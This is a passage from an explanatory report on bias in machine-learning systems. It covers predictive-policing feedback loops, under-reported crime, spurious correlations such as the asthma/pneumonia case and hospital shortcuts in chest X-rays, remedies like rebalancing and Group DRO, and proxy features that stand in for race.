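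They also propose a correction that discards a larger share of the crimes officers find in places they visit often. In the 60/40 example, the police would ignore 60% of the 60 offenses found in A and 40% of the 40 found in B, which leaves 24 in each. A police department could do this without access to the vendor's code, because it changes only the data that go into the software. When the researchers tried it on PredPol's published algorithm, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct split.

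The correction requires accurate records of where patrols went. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop and search people more readily in A than in B, the corrected data will still overstate crime in A relative to B. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work when this assumption fails.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which Lum summarizes in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2016). They ran PredPol's algorithm on police records of drug crime and compared the areas it flagged with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and census data. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the recorded crimes were concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most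 residents were non-White and had low incomes.

According to *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), the algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate for White residents, and to other groups at 1.5 times the rate for White residents. Lum and Isaac also simulated police being more likely to find crime in the squares they targeted, by adding a 20% chance of extra discoveries. The algorithm then favored those squares even more strongly.

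The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any actual PredPol predictions, and PredPol said it used neither drug offenses nor arrests in its forecasts. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* answers that the study's data included reports that led to no arrest, and that the study used drug crime because health surveys provided an independent comparison. The comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes near home, which seems reasonable for possession, the offense in about 65% of the incidents. The study is good evidence that police records misrepresent drug crime, but weaker evidence about burglary, which police usually learn of from the victim.

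### When the records come from victims

*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) estimates that victims or witnesses report around 80% of reported crimes, and police on the scene about 6%. A burglary victim may call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so these records depend much less on where officers go.

In the urn model, if people's reports match the true crime rates and count as much as what officers find, the Oakland area that should get 56.7% of the patrols ends up with about 60%, instead of all of them. The reply from police software companies is therefore good, provided that people report the same share of crimes everywhere.

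*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey in which the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% by district. A model like PredPol's, trained only on the reported crimes, chose 50 hot spots a day. In Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, it predicted only about a fifth as many hot spots as there really were. In Kennedy, where 28% reported, it predicted 26% too many. One low-reporting district needed 2.7 times as much crime as Kennedy for the model to pick a hot spot there.

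This harm can occur without a feedback loop, and it leaves some people with too little protection rather than too much policing. Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This gave many districts about the right number of hot spots, but not always in the right places. By chance, more crimes went unreported in some squares than in others, and a single rate per district couldn't correct for that.

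Policing can also affect reporting. Isaac cites a study of Milwaukee which found that minority neighborhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. But a builder can't assume that disadvantaged areas report less. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research in which assaults between Black people had the highest reporting rate of any racial combination.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) suggests comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that crimes are missing from the records.

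### Evidence from police use

Between 2011 and 2013, police officers in three Los Angeles divisions received a daily map of 20 small target areas, made by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The source of each day's map was chosen at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two. Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as high on days when officers used the algorithm's map, but recorded crime there was also higher.

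According to Akpinar and colleagues, these results come from an analysis by researchers affiliated with PredPol. The more important limitation is that the trial compared an algorithm with analysts who were also looking for high-crime areas, so it couldn't detect a bias that both shared. It also couldn't show whether the existing arrest pattern was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge.

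In November 2019, a large US jurisdiction added burglaries to its PredPol forecasts, which changed where officers patrolled. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) used this change to compare similar squares that did and did not appear on officers' maps, and found that the patrols reduced serious crime by about three offenses per 1,000 squares. The patrols also widened the gap between Black and White people in arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime. For violent crime, the gap widened because arrests of White people fell.

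Patrols that prevent burglaries reduce the number recorded, which lowers the next forecast and weakens the feedback loop. Patrols that look for traffic offenses may find more of them and strengthen the loop. Whether the loop weakens or strengthens can therefore depend on which crimes are in the training data.

Going back to older methods doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. They compared PredPol's algorithm with simpler maps of where past crimes had clustered, and both produced feedback loops. PredPol was the most accurate on average under seven of the eight sets of conditions, and gave the most equal police presence in Black and White neighborhoods under five. But its bias grew faster on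 some measures, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases, the excess patrols went to White neighborhoods, so a city can't rely on Oakland's results to predict its own.

### When a model exaggerates the past

A model can exaggerate a pattern in its training data, which researchers call *bias amplification*, even if nobody retrains it on its own results. Matthews cites a 2017 study in which Zhao and colleagues examined a system that labeled photographs. The gap between the shares of women and men in photographs of cooking grew from about 33 percentage points in the training data to 68 in the model's predictions.

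A model can exaggerate the bias in past decisions when it has to choose a single answer. Suppose managers promoted 60% of men and 40% of women with the same qualifications. A model that picks the more likely outcome for each person will promote all of those men and none of the women. Each prediction is the best available guess about what the managers would decide, but together the predictions turn the managers' preference for men into a rule. Google Translate did something similar in another 2017 example that Matthews cites. A user translated "he is a nurse. she is a doctor" into Hungarian, which has no gendered pronouns, and back into English, and the pronouns switched.

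The cooking result is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from a 2017 image model and doesn't show how much current systems exaggerate differences between groups. Builders can measure the exaggeration in their own model by comparing the gap between groups in its decisions with the gap in the training data. If the gap in the decisions is larger, it may help to use the predicted probabilities or a different threshold instead of always choosing the most likely answer. This removes only the exaggeration, so the managers' original preference remains.

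### Questions to ask about old records

Before training on historical data, the builder should find out who made the decisions. If the label is a recruiter's rating or a manager's promotion decision, the builder can ask several people to judge the same sample of files without names or other obvious signs of sex or race. If they disagree widely, the label depends heavily on who judged the case. If they agree, the label may still be unfair, because the judges may share a prejudice.

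The builder also needs to know what rules those people followed. Isaac reports that arrests for possessing marijuana in public in New York City rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed their enforcement strategy. Most of the arrests were in predominantly Black and Latino neighborhoods. A model trained on those arrests without that history could treat a change in policing as a change in behavior. The builder should mark the date of each policy change in the data and check whether the patterns in the data change at those dates.

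Conditions may have changed since the decisions were made. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Historical bias in AI systems* gives a fictional example of a company that uses income to choose customers. A model trained on data from 2015, when the gender pay gap was larger, wrongly rejects three women out of 20, while one trained on 2017 data wrongly rejects two. A model trained on data from 2019 alone wrongly rejects one woman and one man because it has too few records to learn from. The builder can compare models trained on different periods, but using only the newest data may introduce new errors even if it removes an old bias.

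Finally, the builder should find out whose outcomes are missing. For each group, they can count how many people applied, how many were approved and how many have a recorded outcome. If a group has hundreds of applicants but only a few approvals, the lender needs new evidence about the people it refused before it can say the model works for them. In a fraud model, the builder should also ask how investigators chose their cases, which matters for the training sample in Rotterdam's welfare system, discussed two sections later.

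## Finding and removing spurious correlations

A complete and accurate dataset still contains patterns that a model shouldn't use. Matthews treats reliance on these spurious correlations as a separate antipattern. Builders easily make this mistake because the correlations often raise a model's score in the final test.

### Why training picks up any pattern that lowers error

In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) point out that infinitely many rules fit any fixed set of training data perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the model learns. One of their examples is a model that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model can do well by using the color of the ground.

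Suppose a builder has 1,000 photographs, and training could arrive at either of two rules (the numbers are invented):

| | Photographs | Correct, using the background | Correct, using the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

Ordinary training will produce a model that uses the background rule, because that rule makes 50 errors instead of 100. The rule will also score better on a test with similar photographs, although it gets every cow on sand wrong.

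Many spurious correlations come from a hidden cause. The tide and the brightness of the night vary together, for example, because both depend on the moon. A hidden cause can also lie between the feature and the outcome, as when a diagnosis leads to better treatment, which saves lives.

Some spurious correlations come from the way cases were selected. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have savings and half have a steady job, and neither makes the other more likely. Applicants with a steady job default 5% of the time and those without one 25%, whether or not they have savings. The loan officer approves anyone who has at least one of the two, but records only whether they have savings. Approved borrowers without savings must all have a steady job, so 5% of them default. Only half of those with savings have a steady job, so 15% of them default. A model trained on these records will predict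 a higher risk for borrowers with savings, although savings make no difference to the default rate among all applicants.

The remaining spurious correlations arise by chance. A statistical test at the usual 5% level wrongly finds a relationship for about one irrelevant feature in 20, so a builder who tests 300 irrelevant features will find about 15 that seem to predict the outcome. If the builder retests those 15 on fresh data, on average fewer than one will pass (15 × 5% = 0.75). Retesting on fresh data from the same source won't expose correlations produced by a hidden cause or a selection effect, because they will appear in the new data too.

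### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it isn't causal. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers, most of them about machine learning, and found that researchers usually call a pattern spurious for other reasons, such as that it isn't relevant to the task, doesn't hold in new data, isn't one a person would use, or does harm.

A pattern can fail one of these standards and meet another. The brightness of the night doesn't cause the tide but could help predict it. In online comments, words such as "gay" are correlated with abuse because people often direct abuse at minorities. That correlation is real and stable, but moderation software that uses it will flag innocent comments by the people the software should protect.

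The builder has to decide whether the problem with a pattern is that it fails in other places or that relying on it causes harm, because each problem calls for different evidence. Testing a model in a new place can reveal a pattern that doesn't hold there, but not a harmful one that holds everywhere, as the best-known medical example probably does.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

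In the mid-1990s, a large US project studied whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted each patient's chance of dying. Doctors would admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home, which is cheaper and, for those patients, safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues revisited one of the project's datasets in their 2015 paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died, and has 46 features, such as age, heart rate and blood test results.

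The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which combine the features using so many internal numbers that people can't easily tell what the models have learned. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the neural network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

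Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. One rule linked a history of asthma to a *lower* risk of dying among pneumonia patients, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and that hospitals probably admitted them immediately, some to intensive care. This prompt care worked so well, in their view, that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The dataset can't confirm this explanation because its 46 features don't include treatment.

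The rule described the past correctly, but it was dangerous as a guide to admissions. A hospital that followed it might have sent people with asthma home, withholding the care that had been keeping them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have fixed this, for instance by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk without anyone noticing. They chose a logistic regression model instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

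That caution reduced accuracy only slightly on this dataset. On the other dataset, where the gap in AUC was 0.09, the simpler model would have been considerably worse at ranking patients by risk, so the choice was harder than people who retell the story usually suggest.

### A model that people can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues wanted to avoid having to choose between accuracy and readability. They used a *generalized additive model*, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

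log odds of death = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₄₆(*x*₄₆).

Here *β*₀ is a baseline, and each *f* shows how much a feature's value raises or lowers the risk. Each *f* can take any shape, so risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. An extended version adds terms for a few pairs of features, such as age and cancer. If the baseline corresponds to a 10% chance of death and a patient's terms add up to +1, the chance rises to about 23%.

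The researchers compared the method with others on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Method | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests (hard to read) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (hard to read) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
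| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable models were at least as accurate as the others, so on records like these a builder may not have to give up accuracy to see what a model has learned. Reading a model still takes work, though. The second model has more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers examined only those that contributed most to three patients' scores.

The pneumonia model also had a curve showing lower risk for people with asthma. A developer can delete that term without changing the average prediction, because each curve averages zero over the training data. Other curves showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s because the readable rules had not included them. The researchers suspected they had the same cause as the asthma pattern and recommended investigating before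 removing either term.

Deleting the asthma term gives a patient with asthma the same risk score as a similar patient without it. If asthma is dangerous without prompt care, that score is still too low. A doctor can redraw the curve to raise the score, but has to judge by how much, because records of patients who received good care can't show what happens without that care. Caruana gave a similar example in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, its records can't show the risk of not taking it.

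Caruana's lecture slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, recommend keeping suspicious features in, seeing what the model learns from them, and then editing the terms. Removing the asthma feature before training could move part of its effect to related features, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to recognize. The slides also warn that predicting such patterns raises the model's test score. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so repairing the model will probably lower its measured accuracy, and a builder who looks only at accuracy may undo the repair.

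Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana argues that an insurer setting prices and reserves needs to predict how many patients will die with the care they normally get. The asthma pattern makes that forecast more accurate. Hospital staff deciding whom to admit need to know what would happen *without* that care. Zhang and Coston draw the same distinction for child-welfare hotlines.

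The curves also exposed a problem with the records. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients and between 40 and 120 for none. Apparently, the people who compiled the data had entered zero whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. The model therefore had no data on ordinary heart rates, and its predictions could be meaningless at a hospital that records a normal rate as 70. Most values for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, were also zero, and the model associated a zero with lower risk. Doctors probably hadn't ordered the test for patients who looked well, so a missing value reflected the doctor's opinion of the patient. That association would weaken in a hospital that tests everyone.

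### Treatment thresholds

Treatment can distort measurements as well as diagnoses. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the same pneumonia records, from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. After adjusting for the other recorded risks, it found that the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease, and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. For a patient with an average risk of 10.9%, 20% lower odds would mean a risk of about 8.9%.

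The researchers then looked for signs that doctors begin treatment at round numbers. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so the risk of death should rise with its level. But in records of 76,540 intensive care stays, the risk peaked at moderately high levels, between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and fell at severe ones. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. Blood sodium showed a similar pattern. Patients above 155 mEq/L, a severe excess, were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. Staff gave more water and electrolytes to patients above 150.

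A model trained on these records would rate some of the sickest patients as relatively low-risk, and a hospital that used those ratings to allocate care could take treatment away from them. The same pattern may also help doctors, because if dialysis lowers the risk so much for patients with severe kidney failure, some with moderate failure might benefit from starting it earlier.

Lengerich and colleagues use the shape of a risk curve as a warning sign. Many measurements have a healthy range in the middle, so risk normally falls and then rises. A curve that rises and then falls, or jumps at a round number, suggests that treatment changed at that point. The intensive care records they studied come from a single hospital, and the link to treatment is a correlation too, so a suspicious curve is a reason to ask doctors what they do at that threshold. Medical practice also changes, and in newer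 records the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had smoothed out, while the effect of creatinine had grown stronger.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In images, a model can use details that nobody thought of as features. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two places combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on images from either place alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

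The combined score was high because the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed so much. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861, so a network could score well on the combined data just by recognizing the hospital.

The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right. These heatmaps came from the hospital network, although Bell and Wang say the pneumonia detector used the tokens.

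Better evidence that the pneumonia detectors used the hospital comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied only how much pneumonia each hospital contributed. Every training set had 10,000 patients from each place and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
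| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital predicted pneumonia more reliably, the network's score rose at the two hospitals and fell in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures could be off by about 0.1, but the rise at the two hospitals is much too large to be due to chance.

Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could identify without error whether a test image came from the emergency department or the inpatient wards. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department).

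During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers made an even more extreme version of the mistake. They took X-rays of COVID patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 COVID images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 other images from the NIH. The models lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. Simpler models did no better. Neither did models trained on a dataset from one region of Spain, because its COVID and non-COVID images still came from different collections.

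*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes such shortcuts as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and notes that adding data doesn't necessarily help. How people assemble the data may matter more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a search for image details that separate COVID cases from the rest, though such a search finds only the shortcuts someone thought to look for. It found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

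### Looking at what the model uses

A builder can start by checking how each feature affects the predictions. With a readable model, the builder can plot each feature's effect and ask someone who knows the field about anything surprising. Other models require an explanation tool. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a tool that makes slightly altered copies of an input, records how the predictions change, and fits a simple model to those changes. The simple model shows which words or parts of an image mattered most for that one prediction.

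To test whether explanations help people spot spurious correlations, researchers deliberately trained a flawed model to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the model answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue. After seeing which parts of each image had influenced the prediction, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

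The researchers deliberately built in this flaw to see whether people would notice it, though people often retell the experiment as a model accidentally learning to detect snow. The researchers also didn't test a good model for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have reduced trust in a good model too.

Their experiment with text is closer to the problems builders face. A model trained to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94.0% accurate in the usual test, partly because it used authors' names and details from the message headers. On a new collection of websites, its accuracy was 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, was 88.6% accurate in the usual test and 69.0% accurate on the new websites. A builder relying on the usual test would have chosen the first model, but people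 with no training in machine learning were mostly able to pick the better one after seeing explanations.

Explanation tools can also mislead. A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but not what the model found there. In the X-ray study, the network trained to identify the hospital could do so with at least 95% certainty from an average of 36 out of 49 parts of an NIH image, each taken alone. A pneumonia detector could therefore rely on signs of the hospital even if its heatmap highlighted the lungs.

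The curves of a readable model show exactly how it makes predictions, but not what causes the patterns in them. Caruana and colleagues warn that a curve can change when someone adds or removes another feature. Their pneumonia model shows a small jump in risk at age 67, which might reflect retirement, a change of insurance or random noise.

### Testing at new sites and on the worst-off group

The next step is to test the model at sites that supplied none of its training data. Zech and colleagues found that models performed significantly worse at an outside hospital in three of five comparisons. A drop doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, since the other hospital may have different patients or define the disease differently. The Mount Sinai labels, for instance, included every case in which a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

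A good result at a new site doesn't prove that a model is safe either, because some shortcuts work everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" show one. A model that detects the tube could do well at any hospital but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues warn that a model might similarly use a patient's sex, which neural networks can recognize in X-rays from different hospitals. A model that learned the asthma pattern would probably also do well at a new site, because other hospitals treat asthma patients quickly too.

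Measuring accuracy separately by group can catch the chest-tube shortcut. The builder divides the test cases by both the label and the suspected clue, which gives four groups here: collapsed lung with a tube, collapsed lung without a tube, healthy lungs with a tube, and healthy lungs without a tube. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) uses the standard measure, *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. In the invented cow example, worst-group accuracy is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the animal rule, although the background rule has the higher overall accuracy.

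The groups that reveal a shortcut are often tiny, because a strong shortcut has few exceptions. Bell and Wang report that only 5% of the people with blond hair in a popular collection of celebrity photographs are men. The builder may therefore have to collect more test cases for these groups. The builder also can't form the groups without first suspecting a clue, which is a good reason to begin by inspecting the model.

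### Altering the suspect feature

The most direct test is to change the suspected clue, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between X-rays of people with and without COVID-19. Adding a marker typical of the COVID images increased the predicted odds of COVID, and the reverse swap reduced them. Any edit to an image might affect a prediction, so they also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect.

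For tabular data, the builder can change "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record and compare the model's two scores. This shows whether the model uses the feature, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether it should. The test can miss a clue that appears in several places. If an image model's score depends on signs of the hospital throughout the image, swapping one marker may change the score little.

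### Removing the feature or rebalancing the data

Removing a spuriously correlated feature works if nothing else in the data carries the same information, as might be true of a file number. It often fails with images, because cropping out a metal token leaves all the other traces of the hospital that took the image.

A builder can instead penalize a network during training if its internal numbers reveal the unwanted information. This method removes only the information the builder specifies. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia detector trained this way to ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The detector performed better on images from other hospitals than an ordinary detector did.

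Rebalancing the training data leaves the clue in the data but makes it useless for prediction. The builder selects or weights cases so that the outcome is equally common with and without the clue. In the cow example, giving each photograph of a cow on sand or a camel on grass a weight of 19 makes all four groups count equally. The background rule is then right only half the time, so training will favor the animal rule. Zech and colleagues balanced their hospital data this way in one version of their experiment, with a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals. The network then did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on.

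The rebalanced model had an AUC of 0.739 at the two hospitals, against 0.899 for the most unbalanced version. The higher score depended on recognizing the hospital, which doesn't help a doctor decide which of two patients in the same ward has pneumonia. A manager who compared only the two scores might wrongly conclude that rebalancing had ruined the model.

### Minimizing the worst group's error

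Rebalancing gives every group the same weight, even if one is much harder to predict than the rest. A method called *group distributionally robust optimization*, or Group DRO, instead concentrates on whichever group is currently doing worst. If *L*₁ to *L*ₖ are the average errors in *k* groups, and *θ* stands for the model's internal numbers, training chooses *θ* to minimize

max{*L*₁(*θ*), *L*₂(*θ*), …, *L*ₖ(*θ*)}.

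The method selects the version of the model with the lowest error on its worst-performing group. During training, it gives more weight to groups that currently have higher error. In the cow example, the worst group has an error of 100% under the background rule and 10% under the animal rule, so the method selects the animal rule.

This protects small groups, but it can work poorly when one group's outcomes are hard for any model to predict, perhaps because its records contain many random errors. Training will then keep concentrating on that group, which may make the model less accurate for other groups with little improvement for the group itself.

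### Retraining the last layer

A neural network processes an image in layers. The early layers turn pixels into more useful quantities, such as the presence of snow or the shape of an ear, and the last layer weighs these to produce an answer. A network that relies on snow may still have learned to recognize ears. In that case, the builder can keep the early layers and retrain only the last one, using a small dataset in which every combination of animal and background appears equally often. Snow doesn't help to predict the animal in that dataset, so the last layer gives it less weight. This takes much less computation than retraining the whole network, but it fails if the early layers learned nothing useful about the animal.

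*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared such remedies and found that Group DRO generally corrected models more than retraining the last layer did. It attributes this to Group DRO's ability to change the whole network and use all the training data. But in one artificial dataset, where the original model misclassified nearly all the cases in the smaller groups, Group DRO still misclassified about half of them and reduced accuracy in the larger groups.

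Group DRO requires a group label for every training case, while retraining the last layer requires group labels only for the small balanced dataset. When nobody has recorded the groups, a builder can train one model, find the cases it gets wrong, and train a second model that gives those cases more weight. *$A^2$* (2026) summarizes this method. The aim is to give more weight to exceptions to the shortcut, such as cows on sand, but the errors may also include mislabeled cases, which would get extra weight too.

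Methods advertised as needing no group records may still depend on them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods in its comparison used group information at least to choose the final version of the model. A builder without such records should expect worse results than the published ones. *BiasFlow* (2026) notes that high worst-group accuracy doesn't show that a network has stopped encoding the spurious feature. The information may remain in the early layers, where later training could reuse it.

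None of these group-based methods would have solved the asthma problem. They work when a shortcut gives wrong answers for some group in the data, as the background does for cows on sand. The patients with asthma did die less often, so a model that predicts a low risk for them is accurate. To estimate their risk without hospital care, a builder would need records of similar patients whom doctors had treated at home. If there are too few such records, the hospital can leave asthma patients out of the scoring and let doctors keep admitting them.

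## Finding features that stand in for race, sex or other protected attributes

A feature can be accurate and stay predictive at every new site, yet still do harm because it mainly stands in for race or sex. In Amazon's recruiting tool, the names of two women's colleges stood in for sex. Builders usually try to prevent this by deleting the protected attribute before training. Deletion is quick and looks fair, but the remaining features often carry the same information, which researchers call *redundant encoding*. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst helped bring this idea into legal debate, warning that some of the useful patterns an algorithm finds are just preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality.

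### Why deleting the attribute fails

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 applicants from two districts, and its loan officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B in each district.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Group B applicants | 100 | 400 |
| Approved from group A | 240 | 60 |
| Approved from group B | 40 | 160 |
| Approval rate for the district | 56% | 44% |

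The lender deletes group membership from the data and trains a model to predict approval from the district alone. The model learns the rates in the bottom row. If the lender then approves everyone whose predicted chance is above 50%, it approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. Loans go to 400 of the 500 people in group A (80%) and 100 of the 500 in group B (20%). The lender still makes 500 loans, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 percentage points to 60.

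A model that knew each person's group would have approved everyone in A and nobody in B, so removing that information narrowed the gap in approval rates from 100 percentage points to 60. That gap was still much wider than the one the lender's loan officers had produced.

Much of the damage comes from the threshold. If the lender instead approved 56% of northern applicants and 44% of southern ones by lottery, it would approve 53.6% of group A and 46.4% of group B, a gap of only 7.2 points. Few lenders would use a lottery, but the same proxy feature can narrow or widen a gap depending on how the lender turns predictions into decisions.

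Deleting the protected attribute also hides any disparity, because a lender that no longer has a record of each applicant's group can't calculate the 80% and 20% figures. *Race-Aware Algorithms* likewise warns that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect.

### How much the other features reveal

In theory, many weak clues add up to a strong one. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B shop at a certain supermarket, and that the groups are equally large. Guessing someone's group from whether they shop there is right 60% of the time. With 11 independent clues of that strength, choosing the group that most clues point to is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 clues about 98%.

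This calculation assumes that the clues are independent within each group, which real features rarely are. Someone's income, rent and car all reflect much the same circumstances, so the second and third add little to the first. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested the theory on the health records of about 5.2 million US patients who had reported their race or ethnicity. A model that used only names and addresses had an average AUC of 0.893 across six groups. Adding more than 1,000 other features, including diagnoses, insurance and vital signs, raised the average to just 0.907. The other features alone never did as well.

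That result is reassuring about one large set of medical records, but it doesn't carry over to every kind of data. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which models predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. Other models distinguished Black from White patients using doctors' notes (with an AUC of up to 0.83), although more than 40 physicians who read the same notes could not. In Boston mortgage data, the ordinary inputs that lenders use to set prices predicted race better than ZIP codes did. Removing ZIP codes, a well-known proxy for race, may therefore leave a stronger proxy in the data.

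Developers also cannot remove every input that correlates with race. Yang and Dobbie point out that nearly all the inputs to such algorithms are correlated with it, so almost nothing would be left to predict with.

### Checking for a proxy feature

The builder needs the protected attribute for at least a sample of people, even if the model will never use it. They can start by using that sample to train a second model to predict the attribute from the features, first one at a time and then all together. In the two-district example, the district alone gives the right group 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The comparison with guessing matters when one group is large, because in a sample that is 75% White, always guessing "White" is right 75% of the time without using any features.

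A feature can reveal race without affecting any decision, so the builder next measures how much it changes the output. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, combine the two measurements. By their definition, a model has *proxy use* of an attribute if some calculation inside it is strongly associated with the attribute and also influences the result. They measure the association between a calculation *X* and an attribute *Z* as

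1 − [*H*(*X* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*),

where *H* stands for uncertainty in bits, *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty left about *X* once *Z* is known, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each perfectly predicts the other. They measure influence as the chance that the decision changes when one person gets the value of *X* that belongs to another, randomly chosen person.

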